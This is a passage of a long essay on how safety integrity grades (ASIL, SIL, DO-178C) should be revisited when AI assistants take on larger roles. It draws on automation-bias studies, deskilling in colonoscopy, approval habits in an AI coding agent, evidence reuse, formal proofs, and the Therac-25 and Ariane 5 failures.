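Under ISO 26262, engineers score each dangerous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), then look up its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in a table. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. An event is usually rated C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

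Suppose a steering assistant keeps a car in its lane on the motorway. A sudden pull to one side could kill someone, so the event is rated S3, and people drive on motorways often enough to rate it E4. According to the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, an S3 and E4 event is ASIL B at C1, ASIL C at C2 and ASIL D at C3. The engineers choose C1 because drivers have their hands on the wheel and can easily correct the pull. After a year of faultless steering, many drivers rest their hands in their laps and look at their phones. The same pull now belongs in C2 or even C3, so the steering assistant needs ASIL C or D, even though its code, the roads and the worst outcome have not changed.

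In practice, the car would probably keep its ASIL B. Engineers choose the controllability class before the car goes on sale, and the standard lets them assume that the driver is fit to drive and obeys the law, and so is not looking at a phone. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary brakes, because good brakes do not make people look away from the road, but much less reasonable for a product that encourages inattention by working well. The separate standard on the safety of the intended function asks developers to consider foreseeable misuse by drivers, but it doesn't assign ASILs.

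### The hospital assistant's fourth step

By the fourth step, the assistant places medication orders and the pharmacist releases them without reading them. The assistant already had index 1, the most demanding in the American military matrix, so losing the pharmacist's check cannot move it to a more demanding index.

The matrix does reflect a loss of checking at an earlier step. For example, if the doctor and the pharmacist both approve dose suggestions without reading them, the dose limit is the only remaining check and the index falls from 2 to 1. The index for letters could fall from 3 straight to 1 if the signing doctor stops reading them and family doctors prescribe from whatever they receive.

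The car scheme can show the fourth step in more detail, if one accepts the analogy. A lethal dose is S3, and exposure is E4 because the wards need medicine all day. Suppose the assistant places 1,000 orders a day, one of which contains a dangerous dose, and there is no dose limit.

| Dangerous orders that clinicians catch | Controllability | Grade | Dangerous orders that reach a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
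| 99% | C1 | ASIL B | One every 100 days |
| 90% | C2 | ASIL C | One every 10 days |
| 50% | C3 | ASIL D | One every 2 days |

If clinicians go from catching 99% of errors to catching 90%, the harm increases tenfold, but a manager on the ward would be unlikely to notice because they would still look careful.

Braband and Schäbe's rule of thumb would leave the grade unchanged, because the pharmacist can still override every order. But the ability to override protects patients only when someone uses it, and a brief from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. The grade should therefore depend on how many errors clinicians catch.

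### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of this bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

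Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

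Automation bias probably explains only part of the difference. The control group received correct answers to all six cases, while the other group received them for only three. Even a doctor in that group who ignored every wrong recommendation would have had less help, and would probably have scored lower.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the influence of an AI's wrong advice from mistakes that doctors would have shared with it anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw the suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched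 its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it, after statistical adjustment, and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't, because a hard case can mislead a doctor and a machine in the same way. Seeing the advice therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and with so few doctors even that difference could be due to chance.

Other recent work mostly supports the view that wrong advice does harm:

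- *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.
- *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations based on the images did not significantly protect them.
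- Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations significantly lowered the accuracy of medical students, while correct ones gave no significant improvement. The 111 students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.
- In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most doctors gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, whatever they thought of AI.

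The last result is closest to the hospital's case, because it concerns treatment as well as diagnosis. It also casts doubt on the easy remedy of relying on doctors who are sceptical of AI. The review gives that remedy more support, since in 10 of 11 studies clinicians' attitudes influenced whether they accepted the advice.

These experiments were short, so they cannot show that checking weakens over months. But if doctors follow wrong advice even when they first use a system, a hospital that assumed they would catch nearly every error set the grade too low from the start.

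### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can also keep checking but get worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. Because the system was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with similar ones from the three months after.

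Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. When the doctors used the AI in the later period, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients. The AI therefore seemed to help if one compared only results from the later period, but detection with it was no higher than before the centres had it.

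There are several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which could partly reflect an unusually good three months beforehand. The study also had no comparison centres that never introduced AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

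In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes a reassuring sign that doctors who use such systems learn over time. The Polish result therefore justifies measuring doctors' skill, but it is too early to assume that skill will decline at every hospital.

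If the loss is real, it limits what the hospital can do at the fourth step. Its safety officer could order the pharmacists to start reading again, but pharmacists who have not questioned a dose for a year may catch fewer errors than they did when the hospital set the grade.

### Approving an agent's actions without looking

The best records of reliance over time come from programming. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

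This looks like reliance, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble. It also notes that some users may have been adjusting a default they never liked. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so those who remained may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also released new models during the period, so some of the extra trust may have been a response to a better product.

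Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence that approval can become a habit. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to act but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command.

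Each tester saw one dangerous command, and only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. These two figures compare different people, rather than the same people as they tired. The testers also knew that they were in a test environment with no real project to damage, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Even so, a safety case that relied on a person to stop dangerous commands would need strong evidence that its own users do much better than these testers.

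### Is reliance a change under European law?

The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, which must be a change to the AI system itself. Doctors who stop reading the system's drafts have not changed the system, so their reliance probably does not require a new assessment.

One could argue that doctors who stop checking the assistant's drafts have changed its intended purpose, which includes the provider's stated conditions of use. If the manual says that a clinician reads every draft, a ward where nobody reads them is using the assistant outside that purpose. But this argument requires someone to have modified the purpose, and it is hard to say that a ward has done so when forty doctors have each become slightly less careful. The hospital would find it harder to deny a modification if its managers had cut the time for checking, since that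 would be a recorded decision.

The Act recognises this danger. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets their overseers stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires customers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties make reliance a risk to manage throughout the system's life, but neither article specifies how much reliance would invalidate the original assessment.

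A small addition would close most of the gap. If the conformity assessment relied on people to catch errors, the provider could state in the technical file the minimum share of errors they must catch. A new assessment could then be triggered whenever the measured share fell below that minimum, whether or not anybody had changed the software.

### Forbidding planners to count on a safety aid

Aviation has a rule that approaches this problem differently. Many aircraft carry an airborne collision avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Controllers on the ground are supposed to keep aircraft apart long before the system has to intervene. A government might be tempted to provide fewer controllers where most aircraft carry the equipment.

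Under *Annex 11 — Air Traffic Services*, part of the international rules for civil aviation, governments must decide whether an area needs air traffic services by considering the types and density of traffic, the weather and other relevant factors. They may not consider whether aircraft there carry collision-avoidance equipment. EASA drafted the same prohibition for EU law.

The rule keeps the equipment's role small. If planners removed controllers because aircraft carried the equipment, it would become the main protection against a collision, although its makers had designed it as the last one. It would become more critical to safety without having changed. The rule prevents only planners from relying on the equipment. Pilots must still normally follow its instructions, even when a controller has told them to do something else.

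A hospital could adopt a similar rule by forbidding managers from taking the assistant into account when they decide how many pharmacists to employ or how much time a doctor should have for each letter. Such a rule is easy to enforce because staffing plans are written down. It would also address a likely cause of poor checking, which is lack of time to read.

But the rule cannot stop a doctor who has enough time from losing concentration. It also takes up staff time. Collision-avoidance equipment was an addition to air traffic control, whereas hospitals usually buy an assistant to save time. If a doctor must spend as long on each letter as before, there is little reason to have the assistant write it. The rule therefore suits aids that only catch errors, such as the dose limit in the prescribing software, better than it suits the assistant.

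### When the machine is the better judge

People may have a good reason to stop checking a system if it is better at the task than they are. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had mostly approved. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to justify making the check the default. The test also covered commands that Anthropic called clearly dangerous, and Yang and colleagues found the same product's checker much more lenient towards actions that merely went beyond the user's request. Still, the gap in Anthropic's test is so wide that manual approval would be hard to defend as the safer choice for clearly dangerous commands.

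Doctors are having the same argument. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an article in the medical journal JAMA which holds that a doctor's supervision may sometimes lower the accuracy of AI instead of protecting patients. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports the reply from John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. Whyte is right about a doctor's work as a whole, but his point doesn't settle whether a doctor's check improves a particular task, such as choosing a dose.

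Suppose doctors working alone would write five dangerous orders a day, and the assistant writes one. If a hospital lets the assistant's orders through unread, a fifth as many dangerous orders get through as before. That is still ten times as many as would get through if pharmacists caught 90% of the assistant's errors. Both comparisons can be right, but people who defend reliance tend to make the first and people who oppose it tend to make the second.

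Checking can also make things worse. If a tired pharmacist catches half the dangerous orders but turns two safe orders a day into dangerous ones, 2.5 dangerous orders a day reach patients instead of one. The hospital should then end the check or improve it. Cusacovich and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. Doctors who could see the AI's suggestions may have copied more of its errors, but they included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors who could not see them.

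A system that users rely on needs a higher grade of assurance even when they have good reasons to rely on it, because no one else will catch its mistakes. A hospital that can show its assistant does better without a human check already has part of the evidence the higher grade requires, but staff trust in the assistant provides none of that evidence by itself.

### Measuring when reliance should reopen a grade

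Approval rates don't show whether pharmacists are still checking the assistant's work carefully, because a careful pharmacist with an excellent assistant and a careless one with a poor assistant might both approve 97% of orders. The hospital needs to know what share of the assistant's errors people catch, and how often they change a correct order to a wrong one. It can measure this with the planted errors on its list of triggers, as long as someone intercepts them before they reach a patient. Airports already do this with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of bags and records whether security staff notice them, which also helps keep staff alert.

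The hospital would record in the assessed baseline the catch rate that its grade depends on, then test that rate regularly. Suppose the grade depends on pharmacists catching 90% of dangerous orders. Every three months, the safety officer plants 50 errors of the kinds the assistant makes, and reopens the grade if the pharmacists miss ten or more. If they still catch 90%, the officer will reopen the grade by chance about 2% of the time. If their true rate has fallen to 70%, the test will detect the fall 96% of the time. A single round would detect a fall to 80% only 56% of the time, so the officer should also add up the results over several rounds.

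To learn whether reliance is growing, researchers would need to follow the same clinicians for a year and keep the assistant's version fixed. They should hide its output in some cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, to see which errors the clinicians would have made anyway. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in a random order. Such trials would also show whether doctors lose skill or only attention. The difference matters because more time or shorter shifts can restore attention, but doctors who lose skill need retraining.

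Once the test shows that checking has fallen below the assumed rate, the hospital can restore the checks, add a guard, reduce the assistant's role or gather the evidence for a higher grade. It should also assume only a modest rate of checking from the start. To be 95% confident that pharmacists catch at least 99% of dangerous orders, it would have to plant about 300 errors and see the pharmacists catch every one. Few hospitals could do that every three months, so few should claim credit for a 99% catch rate.

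## Whether evidence gathered for a small role supports a larger one

When the hospital's safety officer raises the assistant's grade, somebody has to produce the evidence that the new grade requires. If nobody can, the hospital learns only that it should not connect the ordering tool. That is useful, but managers who have already paid for the tool will look for another way to justify connecting it. The obvious candidate is the assistant's record of drafting letters for five months without a known dangerous dose, which seems wasteful to ignore.

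The record from the old role provides some support for the new one. How much depends on how similar the two roles are, and for most of the assistant's steps into a larger role, they are not very similar.

### How many failure-free demands a grade needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody calls on it. It gets through one demand without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system as bad as p would manage it only 5% of the time:

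(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p. The table applies the formula to the highest failure probability each safety integrity level allows, and shows how long the hospital would take to collect that many letters at 200 a day.

| Grade | Highest failure probability allowed | Failure-free demands needed | Time at 200 letters a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | Less than a day |
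| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days |

A safety integrity level (SIL) requires strict working methods as well as a good record, so five months of letters are not enough by themselves, even though their number seems to put the assistant at the top of the scale. A single failure would also weaken the argument from experience, because SIL 3 would then require about 4,700 demands instead of 2,995.

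The hourly measure for systems in constant use is much harder to meet. The same formula gives about 300,000 failure-free hours for SIL 1, or 34 years for one copy of the assistant, and 300 million hours for SIL 4. The 3 million hours that Braband and Schäbe want for SIL 1 is ten times higher because it is based on the strictest end of that level.

### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that the demands are independent, that the mix of demands stays the same, that somebody detects every failure, and that the system itself doesn't change. If the supplier replaced the model in the third month, neither version has a five-month record.

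Demands are not independent when many of them test the same thing. A ward that treats mostly hip fractures may send 200 letters about the same dozen drugs. However many of those letters the hospital counts, they will not reveal a fault that affects only one rare drug. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) discusses ways to include doubt about independence in a reliability claim, so assessors don't have to assume independence.

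The mix of demands on a system matters more when its role grows. Engineers call this mix the operational profile, meaning the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call software reliability a "user-centred property" because it depends on what users do. They mention IBM's Watson, which succeeded at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but came to be seen as a costly and potentially deadly failure when extended to medical uses such as cancer diagnosis.

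Suppose the hospital's assistant nearly always copies the dose from the patient's notes, and gets one in 100,000 of these doses dangerously wrong. In one letter in 1,000, the notes are incomplete, so it works out the dose itself and gets one in 100 of these dangerously wrong. Overall, about one letter in 50,000 contains a dangerous dose, so the assistant has a better than even chance of getting through 29,956 letters without a failure.

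Someone then changes the prompt so that the assistant suggests doses. It now works out every dose, and at 1,000 suggestions a day, about ten are dangerous, even though the model is exactly as good as before. Only about 30 of the 29,956 letters tested the skill that the new role needs, and 30 demands without a failure are just enough evidence for SIL 1.

The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging, where developers often train a system on data from a university hospital and deploy it at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. If cases that were rare in the training data are common in the new hospital, the error rate rises.

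The weakest assumption for the letters is that the hospital detects failures. A family doctor who notices a strange dose may correct it without telling the hospital. If the hospital hears about one dangerous letter in ten, 29,956 letters without a reported failure show only that the failure probability is no higher than one in 1,000, which supports the next level down.

The record may also reflect the combined work of the assistant and the doctors, rather than the assistant's work alone. Suppose the signing doctors corrected 30 dangerous doses during the five months and no patient came to harm. The record would look perfect, even though the assistant failed about once in 1,000 letters. The hospital would be wrong to use that record to justify letting the assistant act without the doctors, because their corrections prevented the harm. Counting every correction as a failure would avoid this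 mistake, provided that the software records corrections.

### What can be carried over

Separate counts for each kind of task carry over to a new role much better than one overall total. If the hospital knows the assistant's error rate for copying doses and its error rate for working them out, it can combine those rates in the new proportions to estimate the failure rate in the new role. It can also see which rate rests on only 30 cases. Dong and colleagues propose a more formal method of this kind for programs that sort inputs into categories, combining the operational profile with evidence of how well the model copes with small variations in its input. In 2021 they described testing machine learning against an operational profile as "in its infancy" and knew of only two recent studies that did so.

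Statisticians have also studied how much an old record should count when the system or its setting changes. According to Salako and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) considered both replacing an old system with a new one and moving an old system to a new environment. If assessors have reason to think the new situation is no worse than the old, the old record can support a claim about the new one.

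Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this approach to a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. They say that assessors tend either to reuse all of the old evidence or to discard it, and they look for something in between:

1. The assessors state a few beliefs that they can defend. In the example, they are 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000.
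2. They state how sure they are that summer is no worse than winter. The example uses 90%, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones.
3. They add the scenarios the car has completed without failure in each season.
4. Many sets of detailed probabilities would fit these beliefs. The method uses the one least favourable to the claim, which here is that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

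In the example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Extra winter driving soon adds very little, since it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. The paper omits the proof and the inputs are illustrative, so the eight-to-one ratio can't be assumed to hold generally. Still, it seems right that old evidence reduces the amount of new testing needed but doesn't eliminate it.

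The method is least helpful for the change where the hospital would most like to use it, which is moving the assistant from copying doses to choosing them. The car moves from a harder season to an easier one, but few pharmacists would say with 90% confidence that choosing doses is no more dangerous than copying them. The method is better suited to opening the same letter-writing service on another ward with similar patients. The 2026 paper also keeps the car's software fixed and leaves software changes for later work.

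The hospital can collect evidence for the larger role before it takes the risk. The assistant could suggest a dose for every prescription while doctors prescribe as usual without seeing the suggestions. Software would compare the suggested and prescribed doses, and a pharmacist would review the cases where they differ. At 1,000 prescriptions a day, the hospital would have 2,995 relevant cases in three days. If the doses differed in 5% of cases and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about eight hours a day.

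This kind of trial would miss a dangerous dose that the doctor and the assistant both chose, so the pharmacist should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree. The trial also cannot show how doctors will use the assistant once they can talk to it. Even so, the hospital would learn more about the new role from three days of hidden suggestions than from five months of letters.

### How aviation raises older software to a higher level

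Aircraft makers often want to use existing software for something more critical, and DO-178C has a procedure for this. The applicant compares the possible effects of a failure in the new use with those in the old one, and keeps every record that satisfies the level required for the new use. It must then produce whatever evidence is missing. Moving from level D to level A adds 45 objectives, many of which need an independent check.

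If records are missing or inadequate, the applicant may recreate them by reverse engineering. For example, engineers can read the code of a level D program, write the detailed requirements that nobody wrote originally, and test the code against them. Requirements written from code tend to describe what the code does, including its mistakes, so someone must also check them against what the aircraft needs.

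The applicant can also ask for credit for years of service, but must send the certification authority a plan for using that history. The history is relevant only if the software was stable, the old use resembled the new one and operators reported problems reliably. These conditions closely match the assumptions behind the demand count. Five months of discharge letters would meet few of them.

The procedure works because a conventional program can be read. With a trained model, some of the evidence can be produced later and some cannot:

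| Evidence | Conventional program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of what a failure could do | Can be done later | Can be done later |
| Tests in the new role | Can be done later | Can be done later, with fresh data |
| Detailed requirements | Engineers can derive them from the code | Nobody can read them off the model's numbers |
| Reasons for design choices | Partly recoverable from the code and its authors | Lost unless the developer recorded how it chose and labelled the training data |
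| Proof that test cases were new to the system | Not needed | Cannot be shown for old test cases without a record of the training data |

According to the National Academies, requirements are a problem because training examples take the place of a written specification. They say designers should therefore decide in advance how much data each situation needs and how varied it must be, and a separate team should collect the data for checking the result. A hospital that buys a general language model gets no records of these decisions or data, and its supplier may not have kept them in a form useful for answering questions about drug doses.

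Retraining the model with better records doesn't solve this, because it produces a different model that is well documented but has no operating history. Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis of certification to models that finish learning before they enter service, which at least gives assessors a fixed object to examine. A supplier that expects its customers' roles to grow could keep detailed training records from the start, as though the model already had the higher grade. That would cost far less than reconstructing them later, though suppliers have little reason to do it unless customers ask.

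### Can machine learning reach the high grades?

In 2020, Braband and Schäbe proposed treating a model's mistakes like random hardware failures. Because a trained model will always get some proportion of cases wrong, they would set aside part of the dangerous failures that the grade allows for the model's mistakes.

For a SIL 3 function that may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, engineers might allot half of the permitted failures to the hardware and half to the model. The model would then have to fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, and showing this with 95% confidence would take 5,990 cases without a failure.

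The idea makes an AI system's errors part of an ordinary safety calculation, which needs a trustworthy error rate. Braband and Schäbe require training data that represent real use and want every copy of the system to operate in a similar environment. They demonstrate the method on a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measurement. They call the example academic because they assume the true statistical model is known. At the time, they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application.

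An average error rate also hides rare situations. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that today's machine-learning components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use. The statistical methods behind these components give rare events little weight, so nobody can promise that they will work equally well in all conditions. The Academies propose dividing the system's intended use into situations and verifying its accuracy in each. This would help with role drift, because the results for each situation would still hold if some situations became more common and others less so. But if dose suggestions fall into 50 situations, showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 in each would take about 150,000 cases.

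Even then, the National Academies point out that a system also needs to recognise when it has left the conditions it was built for, and that developers can test this only with unfamiliar inputs they have thought of. Nobody can check before deployment whether those inputs resemble the ones the system will receive, and a new role brings many that nobody thought of.

Standards bodies are still working out what to require. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which focus on AI that assists people or works with them. An assistant that orders medicine unsupervised would fall outside that scope. In industry, the international requirements meant to follow the technical report TR 5469 are also unfinished. No accepted standard defines how much evidence a learned component needs for a high grade, so developers who want one have to justify the grade themselves.

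Large-scale testing, which some engineers hope will close the gap, seems likely to make claims of a one-in-1,000 failure rate much easier to support, but it does less for claims of one in 100,000. A computer can put 300,000 invented patients to a language model in a short time, but the answers still need judging. If a second model judges them and misses half of the dangerous doses, the true failure rate could be twice as high as a run with no detected failures suggests. Invented patients may also differ from real ones in ways that matter, as the National Academies warn about training on simulations. When the claimed rate is one in 100,000, small errors in the judging or the simulation can outweigh the failures that engineers are looking for.

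### Proving the code around the model

A mathematical proof avoids some of the problems with testing. If engineers prove that no input can make a program do a certain thing, the proof still holds when the program's role grows and changes how often each input occurs. Until recently, though, proof was too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

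AI has changed how much work formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are reusable code for building larger programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

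The project started from test programs that the libraries' developers had written. Each one feeds random data to a library to see whether the library crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. It found and repaired hundreds of bugs before completing the proofs. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read them, because a small separate program checks every step. People do have to trust that program, the mathematical description of the computer, and the statement that Claude proved.

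Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that the statement being proved is often too narrow. A test program usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. In their invented example, a library reads data from a 64-byte store. The test program reads once, and the proof that it cannot crash is correct. But another program may legitimately read 40 bytes and then ask for 40 more. Only 24 are left, so the library reads 16 bytes past the end.

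In this small example of role drift, the evidence was sound for the use someone had examined but did not hold for a slightly larger one. Lim and colleagues propose proving statements that cover every legitimate sequence of calls, and have written suitable test programs for 29 libraries. Those proofs are harder, and the researchers have published them as open challenges. They are promoting their own alternative, but anyone can confirm the flaw in the example by following the code.

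Other limits are easier to remove. Anthropic's proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most hospital computers. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof covering the complete behaviour of a Linux program on an x86 chip (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published.

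A proof that software cannot crash also does not show whether it does the right thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, it rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. If the hospital's dose check confused milligrams with micrograms, it could let through a thousandfold overdose without crashing.

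For the dose check, engineers can write a better statement, such as "no order above the limit in the pharmacy's table reaches a patient". A proof of that statement would hold whatever prompt or model produced the order, and it would supply much of the evidence needed for the high grade that a guard requires. Somebody would still have to check that the table and the patient's recorded weight are correct.

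Nobody can write an equally precise statement for the language model. Whether a dose is right for a patient depends on medical facts and judgement that no formula captures, and the National Academies note a similar difficulty in specifying something as simple as the presence of a car in an image. Better theorem-proving does not help without a precise statement to prove. The hospital could therefore soon have proof that its assistant cannot order more than the permitted maximum, while its evidence that the assistant chooses suitable doses within that limit still comes from testing it in the role it now has.

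## Five cases in which the role grew and the assurance did not

The hospital assistant is an invented example, so it cannot show whether people could have foreseen a larger role in a real case. Accident inquiries and court records can help, because they document what a system was first meant to do, what changed and who knew. The five systems here are a radiotherapy machine, a rocket, an airliner, a chatbot and a program that scores offenders. In each case, people relied on evidence gathered or design choices made for a smaller role.

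A grade fixed in advance requires the original assessors to predict the system's larger role. Grading again requires only that somebody know about that role before it begins. In these cases, whether the assessors could have predicted the role has a quite different answer from whether anybody knew about it in time.

### The Therac-25's missing safety circuits

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdoses or complications. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced part of its software to the Therac-6, an earlier machine whose program dated from 1972. On the Therac-6 and its successor, the Therac-20, the computer merely added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 also had separate protective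 circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in a dangerous state. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, it chose not to duplicate all this hardware and relied more on the software.

AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis, assuming that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the machine had never failed in that time, this would show with 95% confidence only that it failed no more than once in about 900 hours, whereas SIL 1, the lowest level, requires no more than one failure in 100,000 hours.

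Two of the deaths happened after an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, the turntable moved to the position for electrons but the beam kept its X-ray settings. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times as much current as electron treatment, because a filter normally absorbs most of the beam. The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads and may have received as many as 25,000.

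The Therac-20 had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the error, and that separate circuits then kept the beam off. The Therac-25 lacked those circuits, and the same error killed people. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, and that overconfidence in reused software is still rampant.

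American rules required AECL to notify the FDA before selling the machine and to show that it was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market. This test compared whole machines and did not require anyone to identify which dangers the software now had to prevent on its own.

The programmers who wrote code for the Therac-6 in 1972 could not have been expected to predict how heavily the later Therac-25 would depend on it. But AECL's designers knew this when they decided to leave out the hardware interlocks, years before the first overdose.

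After the third overdose, in Yakima, Washington, AECL told the hospital that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury. A consultant for a Canadian clinic had already recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator had asked for one, but AECL did not install it then. The check would probably have prevented the last accident, in which the beam seems to have come on with the turntable in a position meant only for aligning the patient. It might not have prevented the Tyler deaths, because the turntable there was where the operator wanted it. AECL eventually added several hardware safeguards, and according to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), nobody reported another accident with the refitted machines.

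### Ariane 4 software on a faster rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused the unit's design, including its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

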